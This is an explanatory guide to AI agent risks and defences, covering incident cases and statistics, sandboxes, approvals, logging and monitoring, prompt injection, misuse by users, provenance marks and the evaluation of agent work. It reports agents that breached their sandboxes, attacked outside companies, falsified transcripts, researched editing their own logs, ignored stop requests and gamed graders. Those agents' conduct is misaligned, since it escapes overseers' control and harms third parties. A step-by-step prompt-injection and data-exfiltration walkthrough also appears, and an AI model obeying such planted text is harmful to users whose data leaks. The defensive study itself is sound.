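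The harm was small but partly irreversible, since Robb can't take his address back from the buyer. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* identifies the problem as the gap between permission for a task and approval of each action within it. A clearer prompt would help, but less than separate permissions for answering questions, agreeing a price and sharing an address.

Robb's remedy was to tell Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup. An instruction like this is weaker than a setting because it exists only as text that the model has to take into account. It can be left out of a summary, as many such prohibitions were in the coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied.

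### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest of the four cases began as a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. A researcher from Redwood Research also took part in the investigation.

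Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared an internal service for installing software that wasn't designed to keep its users apart. They used it to set up a message board. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July many of them began to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and about 700 agents joined in.

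METR concludes that the hundreds of agents that attacked another company mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they could produce the hidden string for any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they looked for clues about that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't implemented the check.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, that the models were operating under reduced safeguards, and that an unreleased research model was the main driver. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, about a week after the attack. Mint lists OpenAI's remedies as better-isolated sandboxes, restricted internet access, tighter control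 over who can use the models, and more monitoring.

METR's investigators had unusual access to OpenAI, spending six days there and seeing over a thousand full transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public details from their report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without a note in the text. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so the totals are approximate.

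The case involved a hacking test with safeguards turned down, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent that answers customers' emails would attack anyone. But some of the causes could also arise in ordinary work. A company can easily give an agent a task that turns out to be impossible. The agent then needs an acceptable way to report that it can't finish, such as a dedicated tool, and a person who reads the report. Telling an agent where its task ends is also not enough. METR found that some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and took part anyway.

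### What the counts of incidents mean

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that asked to remain anonymous. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and was deceptive in some way, and in five it took steps that might have fooled even a user who looked closely. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. That finding predates the Hugging Face attack, in which METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

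OpenAI's own public list of incidents began with six reports and had 19 by 16 October 2026. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, months before OpenAI discovered or disclosed them. Four of the reports were new that week, and Financiarul describes them in detail. In one, an agent assigned to look up public information entered an organisation's internal system, made changes, and kept its access after the changes had been reversed. It downloaded 147,451 rows from non-public tables and didn't mention this to the evaluators. In another, an agent that knew it was not allowed on the internet reached it through outside services, and kept developing its method after the task was over.

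On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them (Hindustan Times). California sued OpenAI the same month, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the figure, which no court has tested.

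None of these numbers is a rate. The number of incidents that a developer discloses is roughly

*D* = *N* × *p* × *d* × *s*

where *N* is the number of runs, *p* is the chance of an incident in one run, *d* is the share of incidents that the developer detects, and *s* is the share of those that it publishes. Only *p* describes the agents. Suppose that one developer has a million runs with 100 incidents, detects 80% of them and publishes half of those. It discloses 40. A second developer has 100,000 runs, also with 100 incidents, but detects only 20% and publishes half, so it discloses 10. The first developer looks four times worse, even though its agents misbehave a tenth as often. (The figures are invented.)

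OpenAI warns that its reports don't show how often misalignment occurs, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The company has been searching old logs, and Știrile ProTV's *53 de imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT, divulgate de agenții OpenAI* reports that its internal count kept rising as staff found cases they hadn't known about. OpenAI also uses its own judgement about which incidents to publish. It chose not to disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki, where they reportedly made over 15,000 edits, because the incident resembled others it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

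Incident counts also depend on what qualifies as an incident. METR (2026) defines overreach as how far an agent *knowingly* went beyond its limits, so an agent that deletes the wrong folder after an honest wrong guess may not qualify. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation, instead tracks reported incidents, and counted about 340 in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day. This rate is per day, not per run, and it can rise because more people use agents or because the press pays more attention. The count also treats an attack by 700 agents as one incident.

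*Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack and found three in which its models had broken into real organisations, or about one run in 47,000. This rate covers only one kind of failure, and only in tests. Most of those tests presumably had no working route to the internet, so the risk in a run that did have one could be much higher. A later review found a fourth incident.

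Evidence from ordinary use is mostly anecdotal. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that several developers reported such losses, so PocketOS was not a unique accident. It doesn't include how many people used the same model without losing anything.

### Disputed causes

Railway attributes the PocketOS deletion partly to how agents work. Abdelwahab writes that an agent acts on an interpretation of its task, which can drift, and that it has no real sense of how much damage a command can do. OpenAI similarly calls the Hugging Face attack an unintended byproduct of models trying to solve the evaluation.

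Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, looks further back, to how the models were trained. In an essay that Forlini quotes, he argues that earlier training probably rewarded successful cheating, because a scoring program that misses a cheat "pays out anyway" and makes the cheat more likely next time. Suppose that honest work succeeds with probability *p*, cheating produces a passing answer with probability *q*, and the grader notices the cheating with probability *d*. If a pass scores 1 and anything else scores 0, cheating has the higher expected score when

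*q*(1 − *d*) > *p*

On an impossible task *p* is zero, so any cheat that sometimes gets past the grader beats honest work.

Bengio's explanation is plausible, and the hospital data case gives it some support, because OpenAI's automated grader didn't consistently flag the agent's behaviour and marked some of its answers correct. But the evidence published so far doesn't settle whether rewards of this kind led to the July attack. METR argues in a proposal covered by The Decoder that, to find the root cause, independent researchers would need to measure how often similar behaviour occurred in training, and ideally remove parts of the training data to see what changes.

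Training a model to avoid one fault may cause another. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that training meant to help models resist prompt injection led the agent to write the email scripts.

Critics also doubt the remedies. OpenAI says it has blocked live internet access during training and evaluation, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, warns that a developer who patches one fault after another without finding the underlying problem is setting up a serious failure later. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks how people can keep control of systems more powerful than themselves. These are mainly questions for the companies that train models. Someone who builds an agent on a finished model usually can't change its training, so they have to limit what the agent can do.

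### Separate accounts with narrow access

An agent should have its own account, with only the access that its task requires. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point recommends this in ITPro's article on PocketOS, along with a separate record of what the agent does. If the lamp company's agent writes product sheets, its account needs only to read the catalogue and edit one folder. With that limit, the agent can't delete an order even if it misreads a request.

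This takes effort to set up and maintain. The agent will also stop whenever it needs something nobody foresaw, which tempts people to grant broad access. Railway already had narrow tokens, but its customer still ended up with the broadest one.

Restricting an agent's account is also useless if the agent can find credentials with wider access. An agent that runs on a developer's own computer can often read the same files as the developer, including saved passwords. Railway now offers agents a connection that leaves no token on the disk, expires quickly and covers only the projects that the user selects. An agent can still call a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that an agent can't go rogue there because it can use only a fixed set of tools.

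### Sandboxes

For PocketOS, a sandbox would have been a copy of the system with no connection to the live system and no credentials for it. But an agent in a sandbox has to work with copied data and can't fetch whatever it needs, and someone has to keep the copy up to date. Code that works in the copy may also fail on the live system.

A sandbox may also be less sealed than its builder thinks. The agents at OpenAI got out through a shared service, and Anthropic's evaluations were connected to the internet by mistake. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company, but it reached a real business with a similar name, downloaded user data and deleted records. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure told the lab that they hadn't noticed the intrusion.

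A builder can check a sandbox's isolation before each run by having a script inside it try to reach an outside address and a live system. Two barriers that each fail once in 100 runs will both fail in about one run in 10,000, provided that they don't share a weakness. OpenAI added a second barrier in September 2026, after an agent in training had got past its internet filter.

### Making actions reversible

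The best place to spend a user's attention is on actions that nobody can undo. For the lamp company, the controls might look like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Read the catalogue | Nothing to undo | An account that can only read |
| Edit a product sheet | Yes, with version control | None before the edit |
| Delete a folder of sheets | Yes, during a delay | Delayed deletion and a notice to a person |
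| Refund a customer | Rarely | Approval above $50 and a daily limit |
| Email every customer | No | A person approves the text and the list of recipients |
| Give out a customer's address | No | A person approves each recipient |

Delayed deletion hides the data at once but keeps it for a set period. It interrupts the agent less than a request for approval does, and it protects against people's mistakes too. The company must pay for the storage, and data that a customer wanted erased remains for longer. The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a folder at 6 pm on Friday, a 48-hour delay runs out on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work. Notifying someone when the deletion is scheduled, or extending the delay to a week, would cover the weekend.

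Hiding a live database still takes the service down until someone restores it. Railway's staged changes can prevent that by collecting an agent's edits and applying none of them until a person has seen the full list. But reviewing the list takes time, and the agent can't test changes that haven't been applied.

### Approvals that people read

An approval request pauses the agent until a person agrees, but it protects nobody if that person clicks "yes" without reading. Adding more requests can therefore make an agent less safe. Suppose, again with invented figures, the lamp company's agent asks 100 times a day and each request takes 20 seconds to read. Reading them all would take 33 minutes. A user who spends five minutes can read 15 of them, and will catch at most about 15% of the harmful ones if they are spread evenly. If the agent asks only before irreversible actions, perhaps five times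 a day, the user can read every request in less than two minutes.

The wording of an approval request also matters. Most people can't tell what they would lose if the request only asks to delete a volume with a long identifier. "Delete the live bookings database and its backups" would have stopped nearly anyone at PocketOS. The harness should build this text from the command's actual target, because a model that has mistaken the live database for a test copy will describe it as a test copy.

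A user who approves requests within a second or two, or has never refused one, is probably not reading them. The usual way to avoid too many requests is an "Always" button, which is how Robb's address reached a buyer. A narrower permission can still be convenient. Muse could have had permission to negotiate for one listing, above a minimum price, until the end of the day, but not to give out an address.

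### Spending limits

A limit on each payment isn't enough by itself. If an agent can refund up to $50 without approval, a faulty loop could issue 1,000 refunds of $49 and lose $49,000. A daily limit of $500 would cap the loss, but on a day with many genuine returns it would also keep customers waiting until someone raised it.

The spending limit has to be set on the account that pays, where the agent can't change it. It covers only money the company has given the agent, so a budget set by the testers would not have stopped the model that paid from a stranger's wallet.

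### Logs and the ability to stop

Without logs, nobody can work out what an agent did, although logs don't prevent anything. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep records of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used. The logs will contain private data, so they need protection too. Reading them can be expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in computing credits in its Hugging Face investigation. The harness should write the logs to a place that the agent can't reach, since the agents in that incident researched how to edit their own transcripts.

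Ordinary software can search the log for several warning signs while the agent is working:

- The agent uses a credential that the harness didn't supply.
- It deletes or overwrites something that it never inspected.
- After a refusal, it tries another route to the same thing.

A second model can look for less obvious problems. OpenAI offers developers such a monitor, which reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work, and tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. The monitor also runs alongside the agent instead of holding up each action. When an OpenAI agent got past the internet filter in September, a monitor raised the alarm in about 15 minutes and a researcher began checking three minutes later, according to Playtech, but the run stopped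 only after about two and a half hours. A monitor that takes minutes to raise an alarm could only have reported the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds, so the harness has to block the most destructive commands before they run.

A person must also be able to stop the agent without its cooperation. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, said that an agent had nearly wiped out her email inbox while ignoring her instructions to stop (reported by Futurism). Telling an agent to stop may not stop it, because the message is only more text in the model's context. A stop button should end the process and cancel the agent's credentials, and someone then has to check for any other access the agent set up while running.

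## Malicious input and deliberate misuse

An agent can also do harm because someone wants it to, either an outsider who plants instructions in something the agent will read or the user who sets the task.

### How text becomes a command

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, so that it follows them as if they came from its user. The material can be a web page, an email, a file, the result of a tool call or a picture with words in it. The US standards agency NIST also calls this "agent hijacking".

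These attacks work because the user's request, the developer's instructions and a stranger's web page all reach the model as tokens in one context. Role labels affect their priority only because the model has been trained to respect those labels, and it can fail to do so. Databases can prevent SQL injection by keeping a visitor's text separate from the command, but current language models have no equivalent.

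A blanket rule against following instructions in documents wouldn't work, because a coding agent installing a program needs to follow the steps in the program's documentation. The agent has to judge whether each step serves the user's request, and attackers write their instructions to look as if they do.

Tools can carry hidden instructions too, since the harness puts their descriptions in the prompt. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security vendor Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, 22% involved prompt injection or tool poisoning, meaning a tool with malicious instructions in it. Of the suspicious agent skills, which are packages of instructions for a particular kind of task, 26% did, and 44% told the agent to send data out. These percentages cover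 only suspicious components, so they don't show how common such tools are overall.

### A harmless injection, step by step

Suppose the lamp company asks its agent to compare switch prices from five suppliers. One supplier's page contains a request, in white text on a white background, that any AI system reading the page use the word "marigold" in its answer.

1. The agent calls a tool that fetches the page.
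2. The tool returns the page's text without its colours, so the hidden line looks like any other line.
3. The harness adds the text to the context, after the user's request.
4. The model writes the comparison. The hidden line has made "marigold" more probable, and the word appears in the report.

The word does no damage, but a stranger has changed the agent's output without a password or an account. If the agent could also read the company's customer list and open any web address, a different hidden line could lead it to look up the customers, put their names in an address on the attacker's site, and open it. The attacker would then find the names in the site's log. This would work even if the agent had no permission to send email, because opening a web address also sends data.

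That theft requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Simon Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Many useful agents have all three. An email assistant, for example, reads a private mailbox that anyone can send messages to, and it can send replies.

An attack can do damage without leaking any data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

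The final reply is therefore a poor place to look for signs of an attack. A better sign is an action unrelated to the user's request, such as searching the customer list during a job about switches. A harness can flag this if it has a list of the tools the job needs. The deadline email would be harder to catch, because marking messages as read is a normal part of sorting mail.

### How often attacks succeed

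The deadline case comes from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and didn't reveal it in its final reply. Dziemian and colleagues report 8,648 successes, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded.

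The participants had an easier job than most real attackers because they could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, but they could insert text only once per attempt and couldn't respond to what the agent did next. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout the contest, so the participants don't seem to have been running out of weaknesses to find.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers newer models. Gray Swan, a security company, tests AI models on 17 benchmarks and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. It collects attacks through public contests. According to the tracker's page, 4,508 people have made 5.7 million attempts in these contests. Of those attempts, 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded, and they came from only 1,179 of the participants. The 2.8% isn't a rate for prompt injection alone, because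 the contests also include jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to break its own rules.

The tracker measures prompt injection in a separate benchmark, which counts a case as compromised if any of up to 15 attacks succeeds. According to iAfrica, the rates ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

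PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* added a different set of attacks to realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and found a similarly wide range.

| Model | Gray Swan, within 15 attacks | PromptArmor, with margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 50.0% ± 7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | Not given | 91.4% ± 4.0 |
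| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Not given |

The percentages in the two columns aren't directly comparable, and the gap between the two Gemini models is too small to rank them. But both tests show that the choice of model matters a great deal. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a reason to stress the danger. It also claims to have the only known benchmark whose attacks succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's 2.5% success rate against that model contradicts this.

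A builder can't infer a model's resistance to malicious input from its capability. In the earlier competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between attack success rates and models' scores on a difficult science test.

### Why a low rate can still be too high

If an agent reads *N* items a day, a fraction *f* of them contain an attack, and each attack works with probability *p*, the expected number of successful attacks per day is

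*N* × *f* × *p*

Suppose the lamp company's agent reads 5,000 emails and web pages a day, one in 1,000 contains an attack, and 0.2% of attacks work. The agent faces five attacks a day, and one succeeds about every 100 days. A vendor whose 1,000 customers each ran such an agent would have about ten successful attacks a day. (Apart from the 0.2%, these figures are invented.)

The 0.2% is the rate for a single attempt on Claude Opus 5, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Within 15 attempts, the rate was 2.0%. If every attempt had the same independent chance, it would have been

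1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁵ ≈ 3.0%

The lower figure suggests that some cases are harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts add less than they would if the attempts were independent. Even so, an attacker with 15 attempts is ten times as likely to succeed as one with a single attempt.

The average rate can also badly understate the danger from an attacker who prepares, because they can practise on their own copy of an agent until something works and then send only that. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had already succeeded against Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, at rates between 44% and 81%. A model that resists 99.5% of attempts may therefore still fail against one particular message more than half the time.

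### Training the model to resist

Model developers can train a model on examples of attacks so that it ignores the attacker's instructions and continues with the user's task. This training seems to help. Schneier on Security reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 2.0% against Opus 5. Someone who builds an agent on a commercial model gets this protection by choosing a resistant model, but can't add to it.

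A builder who uses an open model can train it further on successful attacks, though more attacks don't always make better training data. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden. They used two automated tools to attack the same small model, retrained it separately on each tool's successful attacks, and then tried new attacks on 40 tasks known to be vulnerable. The version trained on 7,132 attacks failed on up to 19 tasks, while the version trained on 4,282 failed on up to 11. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers think a tool that finds one working trick tends to repeat it in different words, so the larger collection may have held mostly copies.

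Training can also make an agent so cautious that it quits whenever a document looks suspicious, which stops the attack but leaves the user's task undone. The researchers' own method, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. The small model then completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.9%. Standard attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still compromised up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks.

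### Filtering incoming text

A filter is a separate classifier that checks each item before the agent reads it. Adding a filter is easier than retraining a model, and the filter works with any agent. However, a filter that discards a whole document also discards whatever the agent needed from it. In one test that Help Net Security describes, the filter PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE did, but the agent using PromptGuard finished the user's task only 16% of the time.

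False alarms are another problem. Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. Among the lamp company's 5,000 daily items, it would catch nearly all of the five attacks but also flag about 50 harmless emails and pages. More than nine in ten of its alarms would be false, and somebody would have to check them or the company would lose some customers' emails.

Stacking filters helps, but less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, because an attacker may write one attack to get past all of them. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), a summary of the International AI Safety Report, notes that layered protections failed in some tests when attackers targeted each filter in turn.

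### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A builder can also keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. Suppose customers email the lamp company about returns. One model, with no tools, reads each email and may output only an order number and one of four reasons for the return. The harness checks that the output has this form before passing it to the agent that handles refunds.

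Hidden text in an email can still make the first model output the wrong order number, so the harness should check that the order belongs to the sender. But the text can't make the refund agent search the customer list, because no sentence from the email reaches that agent. This protection depends on the first model's narrow output format. If the model could write a free-form summary, the summary could include the hidden instructions.

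Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that isolate untrusted input in this way. They point out that a single attack template, with minimal changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests a weakness that training hasn't removed from any major model family. This is a good argument for such designs, though their competition didn't test them.

The main drawback is reduced flexibility. Somebody has to define a format for every kind of document, and each document needs an extra model call. The method also doesn't suit jobs in which the document determines what to do next, such as following a supplier's instructions for filing a warranty claim.

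### Removing one of the three abilities

An agent that can't reach the customer list can't leak it, even if an attack succeeds. For the switch comparison, the company can give the agent web access but no private data. For customer emails, the agent can read the mailbox and write drafts, while a person sends them. An agent that works on the accounts needs neither the web nor outside email. The same narrow access and approvals also limit honest mistakes.

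It is hard to make sure that the ability is really gone. An agent without an email tool can still send data by opening a web address, or by writing a message with an image link that the user's software loads automatically. Fixed rules outside the model restrict which addresses Google's Gemini agent can open or pass information to. *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* explains that these rules are necessary because no detector catches every attempt. Google gives no measurements of how well the rules work. An approved website may also let strangers collect data, for instance through a public form.

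Splitting a job between two agents may not keep untrusted content away from the second one, and the leak can go unnoticed. For example, the accounts agent may read a file of findings saved by a research agent. That file is untrusted because it may contain text from the suppliers' pages. The harness should keep it labelled as untrusted, or pass on only the prices.

This defence is the least convenient, because an email assistant that can't send email is much less useful. But it is the only one of the four that protects against data theft without relying on a model to recognise an attack or on a format being narrow enough. The lamp company should probably start with this defence, then choose a resistant model for the remaining risks, and use a filter to raise alarms, not to delete emails.

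### Users who intend harm

Defences against prompt injection are designed for cases where the user is honest but outside text may be malicious. When the user is the attacker, the harmful request comes through the proper channel, and the agent must decide whether to carry it out.

Leading models usually refuse plainly dangerous requests. On Gray Swan's tracker, a single attack got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse 1.4% of the time and its safeguards against biological misuse 2.9% of the time. But iAfrica reports that such safeguards weaken under sustained pressure across the models tested.

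Fraud is harder to recognise because it is made of ordinary things. An agent that can write, code and draw could produce all of these for one user:

| Output | Ordinary use | Use in a fraud |
|---|---|---|
| A payment reminder in a company's style | The company writes to its own customers | The letter seems to come from the company |
| A picture of a staff badge | A prop for a training video | The sender seems to work there |
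| A payment page | A web shop | It collects the victims' money |
| A list of people who reviewed a product | Market research | It supplies the victims |

Each output may go through a different check. A text filter would pass a polite letter, an image filter would pass a badge with nothing sexual or violent on it, and a code scanner would pass a secure payment page. All three checks could be working correctly, but the outputs are harmful because they belong together and the user isn't the company.

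Stricter checks on each part wouldn't solve this. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 10,000 people who ask for a payment page intends fraud. Refusing them all would turn away 9,999 honest users for each fraudster. Now suppose that fraudsters are 2,000 times as likely as honest users to make all four requests for a company they have no visible link to. The odds of fraud rise from 1:9,999 to about 1:5, a probability of about 17%. That would justify asking the user to prove a link to the company, but only a check that covers all four requests can calculate that probability.

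Users can also split a request across several messages, and this often works. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single prompts against 12 of the 15 models Cisco tested.

A provider can look for such combinations by reviewing a user's whole session, or several sessions together. This requires storing and analysing what honest users do, and many of them would reasonably object. The review also fails if the user makes the badge with one service and the letter with another, or runs an open model on their own computer with its safeguards removed.

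Checks are more reliable at the point where the parts have to be combined. A harness that sends email can require proof that the user controls the address or web domain on whose behalf the agent writes. It can also hold messages to large numbers of new recipients until a person has reviewed them. These checks delay honest users, particularly new businesses, and don't stop a fraudster from copying the finished letter and sending it from somewhere else.

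### Persuasion

A fraudulent letter also has to persuade its reader. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

The donation result is probably more relevant because it measures what people did with money, not only what they said they believed. It doesn't show that AI is three times as good at fraud, since a fraudster also has to get past banks, spam filters and suspicious relatives. But given this result, it is unsafe to assume that a fraudulent message will be clumsy. Someone who receives an unexpected payment request should confirm it through a phone number or website they already know, however convincing the message is.

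Builders can tell little from the quality of an agent's writing about whether it is doing something legitimate. A sales agent that negotiates well could also push customers into purchases they regret. The company should decide in advance what the agent may claim, and the harness can save every message so that someone can check a sample.

### Provenance marks for images

A provenance mark records where a picture came from. One kind is a signed record attached to the file. It names the program that made the picture, and the signature no longer verifies if somebody alters the record or the picture. A screenshot of the picture doesn't include the record. Another kind is a watermark, a slight change to the pixels that people don't notice but a detector can find. A watermark can't hold as much information as a signed record, but it often survives copying, though heavy editing can destroy it.

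Marks for text, images, audio and video were becoming more common by late 2025, according to Help Net Security, which also describes them as fragile. Their main use is in investigations after the fact, where they can link a picture to the system that made it. They are much less useful for deciding whether an unmarked picture is real. Suppose that half the pictures someone receives are generated, and that 60% of those still carry a mark that a detector can read. The probability that an unmarked picture is generated is then

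(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

That is lower than 50%, but far too high for the picture to count as proof of anything. The calculation also assumes that the sender hasn't tried to remove the mark, which a fraudster would. A mark also doesn't show that a picture is deceptive, since the lamp company's own leaflet may have a generated drawing on its cover.

An agent can remove a mark by accident. If it uses a script to resize a picture or copy part of one into a new file, the new file usually lacks the signed record. The harness can compare records before and after each step, and the agent can then attach a new record that lists the edits. If the picture came from a generator, the simplest backup is to keep the original.

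### The EU bans on non-consensual intimate imagery and child abuse imagery

Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery of people who haven't consented to it, whether or not it is labelled as AI-generated. The bans are part of the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to the EU's AI rules that entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

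A builder whose agent makes or edits pictures needs to check both the request and the result, because a request to "change the clothes" in an uploaded photograph may look harmless as text and still produce an intimate image of someone who never agreed to it. The safest rule is to refuse any sexual image of a child, real or invented, and any nude or sexual image of a real person, even if the user claims that the person consented, because the agent can't verify the claim. Users should not be able to override this rule.

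These checks will sometimes block legitimate work, such as a medical illustration based on a photograph, and a person may have to handle those cases outside the agent. They also can't stop someone who runs a modified image generator at home. Help Net Security notes that people have adapted several open image models to produce illegal content.

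## Checking the finished work

An agent that stays within its permissions and isn't attacked can still design a lamp that falls over, so someone has to check its work before using it. The checks range from a program that confirms a file opens to an expert who judges whether a client would pay for the result.

### What each check can establish

Suppose the agent has designed a lamp that customers assemble at home. It delivers an instruction sheet, a web page where customers can rotate the lamp, six pictures for the shop and the 3D model. The table starts with the checks that give the least evidence of whether the company can use the work.

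| Check | Instruction sheet | Web page | Pictures | 3D model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format validation | The PDF opens and has one page | The files are present and the code parses | There are six files of the right size | The file opens and contains every named part |
| Tests that run | Every number matches the dimensions file | Dragging the mouse turns the lamp | – | The script rebuilds the model without errors |
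| Geometric measurement | – | – | – | The lamp is at most 450 mm tall, and no part is loose |
| Inspection of renders | Each assembly view shows the right parts | The lamp looks right from every side | A fresh render of the model matches the picture | No part looks malformed |
| Critic | Follows the steps and looks for a missing one | Tries the page as a customer would | Compares them with the brief | Compares it with the brief and the supplier's drawing |
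| Expert human | Builds a lamp from the sheet | Decides whether customers could use it | Decides whether they would sell a lamp | Decides whether a factory could make the lamp and whether it would stand up |

The later checks come closer to what the company wants to know, but they are less accurate about some things, so a delivery that an expert likes still needs measuring. An expert looking at renders of the table with one short leg would probably have missed the 20 mm gap, which a few lines of code measured exactly.

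It makes sense to run the quick checks first. If a program rejects 40 of 100 deliveries because files are missing or unreadable, an expert who needs 20 minutes per delivery saves more than 13 hours.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents deliver finished work that a client would accept. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects for it, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects cover fields including 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, video, audio, games and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $633.

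Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed scoring list for each project, but found that work could satisfy the items on the list and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

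At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. The professionals had charged $1,720 for those six, or 1.2% of the value of the whole set, so these projects were cheaper than average. Across all the agents, most successes were in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

The evaluators' written reasons show which checks would have caught the failures:

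| Fault | Share of agents' deliveries | Quickest check likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Format validation |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A program that compares the files with the brief |
| Files that contradict each other | 14.8% | Measurement, or a critic that compares the files |
| Poor quality | 45.6% | An expert human |

The last column is a judgement based on the descriptions of the faults. A delivery could have several faults, so between 36% and 53% of deliveries had corrupted files, missing work or both. A simple program could have caught many of these faults, such as a video that ran for 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes, though not a web game that worked but looked amateurish.

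The human judgements have limits too. Three people judged each delivery, taking 11.4 minutes on average, and the majority decided. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is less impressive when nearly everything fails, because two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of deliveries would agree about 95% of the time.

The audits are better evidence. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every delivery that the evaluators had accepted. They also rechecked 50 random comparisons for work that the evaluators had wrongly rejected, and found none. Finding no errors in a sample of 50 only rules out an error rate above 5.8% (1 − 0.05^(1/50)) at 95% confidence. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch, less than half that bound, so its true rate could have been noticeably higher.

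### From 2.5% to 41.3%

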